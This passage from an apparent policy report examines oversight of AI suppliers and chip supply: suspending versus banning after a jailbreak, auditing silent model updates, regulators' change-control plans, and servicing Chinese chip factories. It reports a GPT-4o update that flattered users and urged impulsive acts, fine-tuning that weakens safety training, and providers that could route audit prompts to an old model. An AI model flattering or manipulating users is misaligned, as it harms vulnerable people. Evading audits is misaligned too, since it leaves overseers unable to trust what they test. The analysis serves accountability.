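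Bans can still make such a campaign expensive. If a copier needs 20,000 working accounts and the supplier closes each one after an average of ten days, the copier has to open 2,000 new accounts a day. If the supplier closes them after an average of two days instead, the copier has to open 10,000 a day, each with a plausible name, email address and means of payment. At some point it becomes cheaper for the copier to do its own research. But the supplier cannot take back answers the copier has already collected, so a ban after the campaign has finished achieves very little.

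Suppliers could find these networks faster if they pooled information, since a reseller banned by one company may move its customers to the next. A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering foreign distillation campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### How the two tools compare

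| | Suspending the model | Banning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under five hours from letter to shutdown | Seconds once the supplier has found the account, but finding it can take weeks |
| Precision | Stops every user, dangerous or not | Stops known abusers and misses those who look ordinary |
| Harm to bystanders | All customers lost both models, most of them for over two weeks | Falls mainly on customers the supplier bans by mistake |
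| Effect on the danger | Removes what only that model can do, for as long as it is off | Interrupts an operation, and the user may return |

Suspending a model makes sense when the danger is grave, depends on a capability only that model has, and could come from almost any user. A jailbreak that let anyone design a pandemic virus would qualify, and waiting to identify the abusers would be reckless. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique met at most the third condition. Banning users makes sense when the danger comes from a few people who have to work with the model for days or weeks. For cases in between, a filter or an approved list can remove one capability and leave the rest of the service running.

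The June shutdown also harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. Mythos 5's users were mostly looking for flaws in important software so that its makers could fix them. They lost the model for two weeks or more, while attackers using other tools could continue.

### What would show whether the suspension reduced risk

Counting cyberattacks before and after a suspension would not establish whether it worked. If an average 18-day period has 100 serious attacks, chance alone will often move the count by 10 in either direction, so we could not detect the effect of a suspension that prevented five.

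Anthropic's records would be more useful because they could show how many accounts used the technique between 9 and 12 June, and whether any of them targeted real systems. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it may have deleted those records by mid-July unless it set them aside for the investigation.

An independent test could then measure how much the technique added. Testers would give the jailbroken Fable 5 and the best alternatives the same programs, with flaws that were not in any model's training data, and count the working exploits each model produced with the same time and money. The test should include harder targets, because Amazon's examples were easy enough for every model. If Fable 5 did no better than GPT-5.5 or Kimi, then withdrawing it did not protect anyone from this technique.

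The calculation should also include the losses to defenders. Suppose 50 attackers would have used the jailbreak during the suspension, and it would have raised each one's chance of a successful break-in from 10% to 12%. The suspension then prevented one break-in. Suppose also that 200 security teams lost a tool, and the resulting delay let an attacker exploit an unfixed flaw at one team in 100. The suspension then also caused two break-ins. These numbers are made up, but Anthropic and its Glasswing partners could estimate the real ones from their logs and repair records, and CAISI could run the test.

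## Do updates strengthen or weaken oversight?

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, every customer got its new classifier at once, whether they wanted it or not. Suppliers change hosted models throughout the year, often for reasons unrelated to safety. A supplier can use the same update process to repair a dangerous model overnight or to replace a model that a hospital has spent months testing.

### How a supplier changes a hosted model

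The biggest updates change the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers train a model that can already predict text to imitate good answers from people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

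A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It can also replace a classifier, change how long the model reasons before it answers, or update the software that runs the model on its chips. The model name that customers see usually stays the same.

OpenAI tests a new version in several steps. Automated tests measure its skills and safety. Experienced staff then talk to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Next, OpenAI gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. If the results look good, it releases the new version to everyone. As long as it keeps the old version, it can roll back by sending users' requests there again.

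The supplier eventually retires the old version. According to Anthropic's list of models, each current one will remain available for at least a year after its release. Retirement need not be final, because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by the next day every user had it. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and it had one default personality for all of them.

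OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery by weakening the main training signal, which had been limiting it. One change added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which could reward flattery because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Before OpenAI released the new version, automated tests had looked good and users in the trial had liked it. The release process had no test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured what users liked, and they liked being flattered.

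The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

This is good evidence that a supplier can correct a model quickly, but the supplier had also caused the problem with an update. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so nobody outside the company knew to look for it. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, test for flattery, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the ratings are good.

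### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. The first reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen.

The second change was meant to save time when a user came back after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later step. Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The third change was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic later found lowered the score on one test by 3%.

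None of these changes modified the models' weights, and they did not affect developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). But programmers who relied on the tool were angry. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice about an earlier fault, in which an update to the software that runs the models degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1.

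| What the supplier changed | Start | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's weights | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | About 5 days |
| Software running Claude Opus 4.1 | 25 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 56.5 hours |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code's record of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
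| Claude Code's instructions on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

The 34-day case resulted from a deliberate choice, which Anthropic explained to users and then reconsidered. In the 15-day case, the company needed more than a week to find the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Anthropic says users' reports helped it find and fix the problems.

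Privacy rules can make it slower to find faults in a deployed system. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company as saying, in its explanation of a run of faults in 2025, that internal controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A hospital has good reason to want such controls, but they make it harder for the supplier to notice when the answers the hospital receives get worse.

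### When the tested model is gone

Suppose the hospital tests a hosted model in January on 2,000 of its own records and approves it for discharge letters. If the supplier changes the weights in March, the January results are for a model that is no longer in use. A regulator that checks a model only once, before approving it, has the same problem.

Suppliers' main answer is to sell versions identified by date. A developer can ask for the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024, and OpenAI will keep serving that version until the company retires it. People who use ChatGPT have much less choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it pulled GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning and disrupted some users' established ways of working, according to *Don’t Mistake Advancements for Improvement*, by the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters (Hron, 2025). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after complaints, then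 removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 with two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026).

Dated versions expire too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months later. The announcement gives no reason for the shorter notice. A hospital that needs four months to test a replacement would have to go without a model for a month or use one it had not finished testing.

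### Detecting a change from the answers

A customer can check whether a model has changed without relying on the supplier's word. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) showed how to do this by comparing two sets of answers, one from the service today and one from a trusted reference, such as published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

The auditor asks the model to continue each of 25 Wikipedia snippets about ten times, and counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. The distance between the old and new answers is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers into two random groups and recalculates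 the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the model has changed.

In simulations, the test's median detection rate was 77% across alterations such as compressing the weights to save money. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by Meta's published weights.

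Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test had almost no power when a provider swapped only a fifth of the answers. It could also raise a false alarm when two providers ran the same model on different software.

Checking every hour would also be expensive, at about $146 a year per service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that cuts this to 14 cents. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services report the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers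 about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

Only about a quarter of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, report these probabilities. In a later test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes to a model from its answers alone. They searched for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely output, because even a tiny change to the model will break the tie.

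The method also relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" are equally likely, and an update raises the model's internal score for "Yes" by 0.01. At the usual temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need more than 100,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of answers is enough. An unchanged model would give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time by chance, but it would do so on five separate prompts only about once in 1,000 tests.

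The test scored 0.9 on small models that the researchers had deliberately altered. The score is the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers also watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had begun answering requests for one Mistral model with a different model.

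These tests show that something has changed, but not whether the change is a security fix, new chips or a back door. They would therefore add little in a military network, where the customer already knows when the weights change. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

Suppliers control the settings that the tests need. The latest version of Anthropic's API, dated 21 October 2026, rejects any request that sets a temperature, so auditors can't run the 2026 test on it as designed. Anthropic may not have had auditors in mind, but a regulator that wants outside monitoring would have to ask suppliers to keep the necessary settings available.

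### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices need a way to permit updates without reviewing each one from the beginning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI device submit a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their likely impact. For example, the maker of a program that reads scans might plan to retrain it every year on new images and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

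The FDA reviews the maker's plan for changes to an AI medical device along with the device itself. The maker can then release any change the plan covers without a new application, though some other changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on sale that the supplier did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. A customer who makes such a change can take on the supplier's legal duties. *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rule.

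CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses a hard case in which the supplier of a program that ranks job applicants replaces the general-purpose model inside it, and the program's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the supplier needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the original one anticipated such an upgrade. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series.

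This gives suppliers a reason to describe their future changes as broadly as they can. A regulator that accepted "upgrades to the underlying model" as a planned change, without setting a standard the upgrades must meet, would be approving models that do not exist yet.

Both systems work best when the maker of a product controls its updates. A company that builds a medical device on a model hosted by OpenAI can plan its own changes, but it can't stop OpenAI from retiring the model.

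### A better risk score and a worse ward alarm

Even a well-planned update can cause harm elsewhere. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another company's program uses that estimate after surgery to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarm on the ward. The alarm is less sensitive for low-risk patients, so that nurses don't have to answer constant false alarms. The first company then updates its program with newer data, as its approved plan allows.

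CERRE gives no figures, so suppose the hospital operates on 10,000 patients a year and 500 of them later deteriorate. The sensitive alarm detects 95% of them and the less sensitive one detects 70%. The hospital classes anyone with an estimated risk above 10% as high-risk. Surgery has become safer, so the old program overestimates the risk. The update corrects this, and 1,000 patients whose true risk is about 8% move into the low-risk group.

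| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the high-risk group | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| High-risk patients who deteriorate | 400 | 320 |
| Of these, caught by the alarm | 380 | 304 |
| Low-risk patients who deteriorate | 100 | 180 |
| Of these, caught by the alarm | 70 | 126 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 50 | 70 |

The risk estimates are now more accurate, but the ward alarm, which nobody has changed, misses 40% more patients who need help. A test of the risk program alone would show an improvement, and the update probably would not count as a substantial modification. The hospital might not notice the problem for a long time, because missed cases would rise from about four a month to about six, and monthly numbers vary by that much anyway.

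The hospital could correct this quickly by lowering its 10% cut-off, but only if it knew about the update and tested the two programs together. A plan that the FDA or an EU assessor approves for one device doesn't ensure that anyone will run that test.

### Fine-tuning through the supplier

Suppliers also change models at a customer's request. If the hospital sends its old discharge letters to a supplier for fine-tuning, the supplier can screen the letters for harmful material, test the finished model and watch how the hospital uses it.

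Besides screening the data, the supplier has to test the finished model's safeguards each time the customer trains it, because training a model for one task also changes how it handles others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming code and could then detect a difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. In a 2024 paper that Chauvin and colleagues cite, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the customer did not intend it, and Toh and Jain noted that attackers do this deliberately.

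OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models, which for GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January 2027. A hospital with its own fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose it eight days after it loses the ability to train a replacement through OpenAI. If the hospital switches to an open-weight model, OpenAI's screening and monitoring will no longer apply.

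### One mistake for every customer

A supplier's updates go to all its customers, so a fault or an attack can reach all of them. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried the company's genuine digital signature. The hackers then broke further into far fewer networks, including those of several US government departments.

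In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals. The company withdrew the file in under 80 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Some customers who had chosen to stay one version behind as a precaution still got the file, because that setting covered CrowdStrike's main program and not this kind of update.

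A hosted model is easier to restore than those computers because the supplier runs the machines itself, but it is just as vulnerable to someone inside the company. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions three times on the social network X, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. An employee who can edit the system prompt can change the model's behavior for every user without training anything.

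Releasing an update in stages gives some protection. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of computers first, it could have seen the crashes and stopped the release. Staged release works less well against an attacker who is willing to wait. The code in Orion stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and a company that watched the first 1% for three days would have seen nothing wrong.

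### What suppliers could promise

CrowdStrike's cautious customers found that their version setting did not cover everything that could change. Dated model versions can have the same gap if they fix only the weights. Under a better guarantee, the supplier would issue a new version name whenever it changed the weights, its standing instructions or the default settings. The hospital's January tests would then stay valid for as long as it kept using the version it had tested.

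Safeguard classifiers should stay outside this guarantee, because a supplier must be able to block a new jailbreak the same evening. The supplier could instead keep a public log of changes to the classifiers, with the date of each change and the kinds of request it affects, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The hospital could rerun a few hundred standard cases whenever the log showed a change that might affect medical questions.

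The guarantee also needs an exception for serious faults. Without one, a customer who had chosen the flattering GPT-4o by name could have insisted on keeping it. A supplier that used the exception should have to give its reasons soon afterwards, so that it could not claim safety as the reason for retiring a model to save money.

Customers also need time to run the old and new versions side by side, which costs the supplier money. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's retirement date, which would suit a large hospital better than a small clinic. A public health service could negotiate this for all its hospitals.

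After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to the tool's instructions, plus waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable. These measures are sensible, but customers can't check whether the company follows them. Requiring a second person to approve every change to a system prompt would make it harder for one employee to change one alone, as an xAI employee did. Outside monitoring could catch some changes that suppliers don't announce. It costs about two dollars a year for each service, so cost is not the main obstacle.

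Regulators could enforce much of this through the companies that build on hosted models. Before approving a medical device, the FDA or an EU assessor could check that the maker's contract with the model's supplier guarantees fixed versions, notice of changes and time to test a replacement.

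## How long do AI chips and chipmaking tools run without their makers?

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own server without the model maker's updates, but only while its chips work. If a chip fails and the chipmaker won't help, the hospital needs a repair shop or a new chip from another source. China has the same problem with its banned Nvidia chips. It also depends on foreign machines to make its own chips, and those machines need far more maintenance than a server.

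### What service engineers do in a chip factory

A chip factory builds chips layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a deposition machine adds a film of material, a lithography machine prints a pattern on it with light, and an etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines check for defects and take measurements to keep each step within narrow limits. Fuller points out in the journal *China Leadership Monitor* that without good inspection and measurement machines, the whole factory becomes much less efficient.

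A lithography machine moves the wafer under its lens on a table called the wafer stage. Service engineers recalibrate the stage so that each new layer lines up with the ones below. They also replace worn sensors and optical parts, keep the light source steady and install software updates. Many etching and deposition machines hold the wafer on an electrostatic chuck, a plate that grips it with an electric charge. Factories have to replace these chucks regularly, according to the South China Morning Post.

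Output usually falls well before a neglected machine stops. Small errors in alignment, temperature or vibration lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. War on the Rocks makes this point about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell to China, but the immersion machines China has are similarly vulnerable. Without EUV, a factory has to print its finest layers in several exposures, and each exposure adds a risk of misalignment, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* explains.

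Counting the machines still in operation can understate the effect of a service ban. In an invented example, a chip needs 60 exposures, each of which ruins 0.3% of the chips on the wafer, and about 84% survive all 60. If the machines drift until each exposure ruins 0.6%, only about 70% survive. The factory then has a sixth fewer chips to sell, although every machine is still running.

### American engineers leave YMTC

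Since October 2022, the US has banned American companies and citizens from supporting China's advanced chip factories without a license. The ban soon affected Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives. Within about a week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam pulled out dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to installed machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*.

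The rules applied to YMTC's production of NAND with 128 or more layers of storage cells, but Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could keep buying tools for their Chinese factories for a year without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. The rules also affected staff with US citizenship. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and YMTC let a number of its American core staff resign. The market research firm TrendForce reported the resignations in *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* (2022) and thought tougher sanctions might end YMTC's attempt to catch up with its foreign rivals.

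The attempt continued. By September 2024 YMTC had released 232-layer chips that could compete with those of Micron and Samsung, TechNode (2024) reported, citing an analysis by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech had taken over more of the main production steps. YMTC had also been working with Chinese companies to replace parts in its Lam machines, including the chucks, unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post.

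This is the best evidence that a factory can survive losing its suppliers' engineers, but it has two weaknesses. Taking a chip apart proves that the factory can make it but doesn't show how many it makes or throws away. YMTC had also replaced only some of what it lost, since it still depended on key tools from ASML and Lam, and non-American staff were still allowed to service ASML's lithography machines.

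### What the Dutch still allow

Washington has tried for years to end that service as well. In April 2024 the Biden administration was pressing the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to China before Dutch controls began that January (Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). By August the Dutch reportedly planned to let ASML's service licences for its best immersion machines expire at the end of the year. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, adds that Washington had threatened to stop the service on its own if the Dutch and Japanese would not.

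The measures that followed were milder. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the Dutch government took over licensing of two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, from Washington on 6 September, and it already controlled the 2000i and its successors. A few days later the foreign ministry confirmed, in a statement carried by the trade journal AJOT, that ASML also needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines already in China. The ministry also indicated that it was not planning further limits on servicing.

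A licence requirement lets the Dutch government slow or stop the flow of parts without passing a new law. But the government had a strong reason not to do so, since China accounted for 49% of ASML's sales at the time, according to Domino Theory.

ASML's engineers are still in Chinese factories two years later. They can keep a machine working but may not improve its alignment or raise its output by more than 1%, according to the technology site Fudzilla's summary of a Financial Times report. Officials may find these limits hard to enforce, because a new stage or sensor can be both a replacement and an improvement.

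The continued service also means that nobody has properly tested the forecasts of what would happen without it. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the machines might stop working by 2025. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* was more cautious, saying that ASML's immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and much longer without a spare part, though without parts each would eventually become "an idle boat anchor".

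### SMIC's bad quarter

The clearest production trouble on record at a restricted Chinese factory came in early 2025 at SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. A problem during annual maintenance made production less precise and lowered the yield. SMIC also found faults in newly installed machines. Its revenue grew 1.8% in the first quarter, below its forecast of 6% to 8%, according to SMM, a Chinese industry news service. The Edge Singapore reported that the company expected sales to fall 4% to 6% in the second quarter. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, thought the effects would last another four to five months (GMT8 Press' *SMIC International* (2025)).

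Tom's Hardware, in *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*, linked the accident to the American service ban, reasoning that SMIC's own engineers now have to do work they aren't formally qualified to do. That may be right, but SMIC did not blame the ban or say which machine was involved or who had been working on it. Factories with full supplier support also have accidents during maintenance. SMIC lists shortages of parts, software and service support among the risks in its results for that quarter, but companies list many risks that never materialise.

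The accident and the faulty new machines together cost SMIC at most about 6% of its first-quarter sales. Revenue was $2.247 billion, about $90 million to $140 million below the company's forecast. Tom's Hardware estimates that SMIC also diverted $30 million to $75 million from research to fix the new machines. The factories kept running throughout, and SMIC shipped 15% more wafers than in the previous quarter. Zhao blamed the revenue shortfall on a lower average price.

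A loss of this size would concern shareholders but would hardly stop a company that Beijing supports. But it suggests that faulty maintenance can affect a factory for months after the machine is running again.

### Second-hand parts and former ASML customers' engineers

According to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware, SMIC and other state-backed Chinese chipmakers have been improving their ASML immersion lithography machines with wafer stages, optical parts and sensors from secondary markets. Some of the parts come from dismantled machines abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. ASML says it does not support upgrades beyond what the law permits.

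Engineers who can fit a better wafer stage can probably do much of the routine repair as well. But they have been working on machines that ASML still maintains, which is easier than keeping those machines running alone. Second-hand parts might also become scarce. A few factories can buy dismantled machines without much trouble, but if ASML stopped supplying everyone in China, all the factories there would be bidding for the same parts.

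Factories in China may also have bought machines early because they feared a ban, and newer machines need fewer repairs for a while. ASML's sales in China rose by 109% in a single quarter, according to Rochefort (2026), in *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributed the strong demand to China building more chip factories, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Both explanations could be true, and total sales aren't enough to tell them apart.

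### Would someone else service the machines?

Fouquet says a ban would not stop the machines. At an event in November, he predicted that if ASML left, somebody else would immediately start servicing them under another brand. He said that this had already happened to other toolmakers and that the factories were still running. The fullest account of his remarks is 王 (2026), *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha.

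ASML has a large business in China to protect, so Fouquet has a strong incentive to tell Washington that a ban would fail. YMTC's record supports part of his claim. But he gave no yield figures, and a factory can keep running while scrapping far more wafers than before.

The think tank CSIS also criticises the MATCH Act, but expects the opposite effect on output. Its *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that YMTC and the memory maker CXMT rely so heavily on ASML that abruptly ending sales or service would reduce what they can produce, though it does not estimate by how much or how soon. CSIS worries that the lost output would hurt buyers elsewhere, including American AI companies, because demand from AI data centres has already made memory scarce. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

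@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years' experience in lithography, also objects in *Lithography War* that a ban meant to slow China down would give it what it needs to build its own machines. The engineer estimates that China has 350 ASML immersion machines, worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, could service them, take them apart and collect the data they generate. According to the engineer, ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the factories that own the machines can't see it.

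The argument works only if ASML's presence keeps Chinese toolmakers away from the machines. It probably does to some extent, since a factory that let a competitor dismantle a working machine would risk losing ASML's service. But a determined government could already set aside one old machine for study, and copying a machine is much harder than dismantling it. The claim about the data is more interesting, but outsiders can't check it. If it is correct, the main drawback of a ban would be better Chinese machines years later, which measures of factory output wouldn't capture.

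A ban on servicing would also weaken oversight. Fouquet says ASML knows what condition its machines are in because it services them. Its engineers are among the few outsiders who see the inside of China's chip factories, and under a ban they would have to leave.

### Replacing the machines instead

China is trying to make repair less important by building its own lithography machines. It has begun early production of immersion machines, with about five planned for this year and 20 for next, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. ASML shipped 131 last year. Analysts told Reuters they doubted that a handful of machines would affect ASML's earnings soon. CSIS estimates that domestic lithography meets about 1% of China's needs, and an executive who supplies big Chinese chipmakers called it "still a blank spot" in Nikkei's *Can China build its own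 ASML?*.

At 20 machines a year, China would need more than 17 years to replace its 350 ASML machines. The number that a service ban would stop each year matters more, but nobody has published that rate. If one in ten stopped each year for lack of parts, China would lose 35 in the first year, more than next year's 20 domestic machines could replace even if they worked as well as ASML's. If one in 20 stopped, China would lose 17 or 18, and the domestic machines might make up the loss.

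The parts that Chinese companies find hardest to make are a clue to what would fail first. An immersion machine has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen main groups, and China lags in two of those groups, the lenses and the light source, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML-owned Cymer dominate the market for light sources. The Chinese firm RSLaser has supplied light sources for older machines, but a powerful, stable one is much harder to make. A service ban would therefore hurt more if Japan joined it.

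In December 2025, Beijing told China's chip factories to buy at least half of their tools from Chinese companies, according to CSIS, though it gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to import lithography machines.

### The repair shops of Shenzhen

AI chips are much easier to keep running. In July 2025 Reuters found that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia processors that the United States had banned from sale there (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). Most were H100s, which were banned before they went on sale, so nearly all of them must have been smuggled in or otherwise obtained by evading the ban.

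One shop had repaired gaming chips for 15 years before it started repairing AI processors in late 2024. By the following summer it could repair up to 500 of them a month and had a test room for 256 servers. A second shop could repair up to 200 a month. The shops test software, fix fans, find faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. The first charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, and the second charged about a tenth of the chip's original price.

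Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces a faulty chip under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, and their owners were willing to pay to have them repaired. This repair trade is good evidence against an Nvidia spokesperson's claim to Reuters that running restricted chips without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

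Nvidia's refusal to support smuggled chips has not put them out of use, and the company has nothing more to withhold unless it gains a way to disable chips remotely. Nvidia may be right that the owners of these chips get worse service. They have no warranty, and a company with a large cluster may wait weeks for a repair when Nvidia would have sent a replacement. Washington could still make Nvidia stop supporting chips it has sold to China legally, such as the H20, but their owners would probably take them to the shops that already repair smuggled ones.

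### How fast a stock of chips shrinks

The best-known public figures on chip failures come from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory caused 220 interruptions. If every interruption meant a dead chip, 1.34% of the chips failed in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Most interruptions probably did not mean a dead chip, since engineers can often clear a fault by restarting the machine, so 9% is a pessimistic estimate of permanent yearly losses in a well-run data centre.

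The people in the trade whom Reuters interviewed were more pessimistic about chips in China, though they were estimating rather than counting failures as Meta did. They said an Nvidia processor generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. At that rate, between a fifth and a half of the chips would need repair each year. This is probably too high for a whole country, because repairers mostly see old and overworked chips and their figure includes broken fans.

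The table starts with 10,000 chips and applies both estimates for three years, with different rates of successful repair.

| Chips that fail each year | Left after three years with no repair | With 70% of failures fixed | With 90% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (from Meta's count) | 7,500 | 9,200 | 9,700 |
| 20% (repairers' low estimate) | 5,100 | 8,300 | 9,400 |
| 50% (repairers' high estimate) | 1,250 | 6,100 | 8,600 |

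The repair rates are assumptions, and the calculation generously treats repaired chips as being as reliable as the others. Even so, the repair success rate matters more than the failure rate. An owner with a 20% failure rate and good repairers ends up with more working chips than one with a 9% failure rate and no repairers.

The shops also appear to have enough capacity to make a difference. The two that gave figures could together repair 8,400 chips a year, enough to cover every failure in a stock of about 93,000 chips at the 9% failure rate, or 42,000 at the 20% rate. If each repair costs a tenth of the chip's price and 9% of chips need one every year, annual repairs would cost under 1% of the chips' price when new. A shortage of parts would probably limit repairs before cost did, but every chip that is beyond repair can supply parts for others.

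### Broken chips and outdated chips

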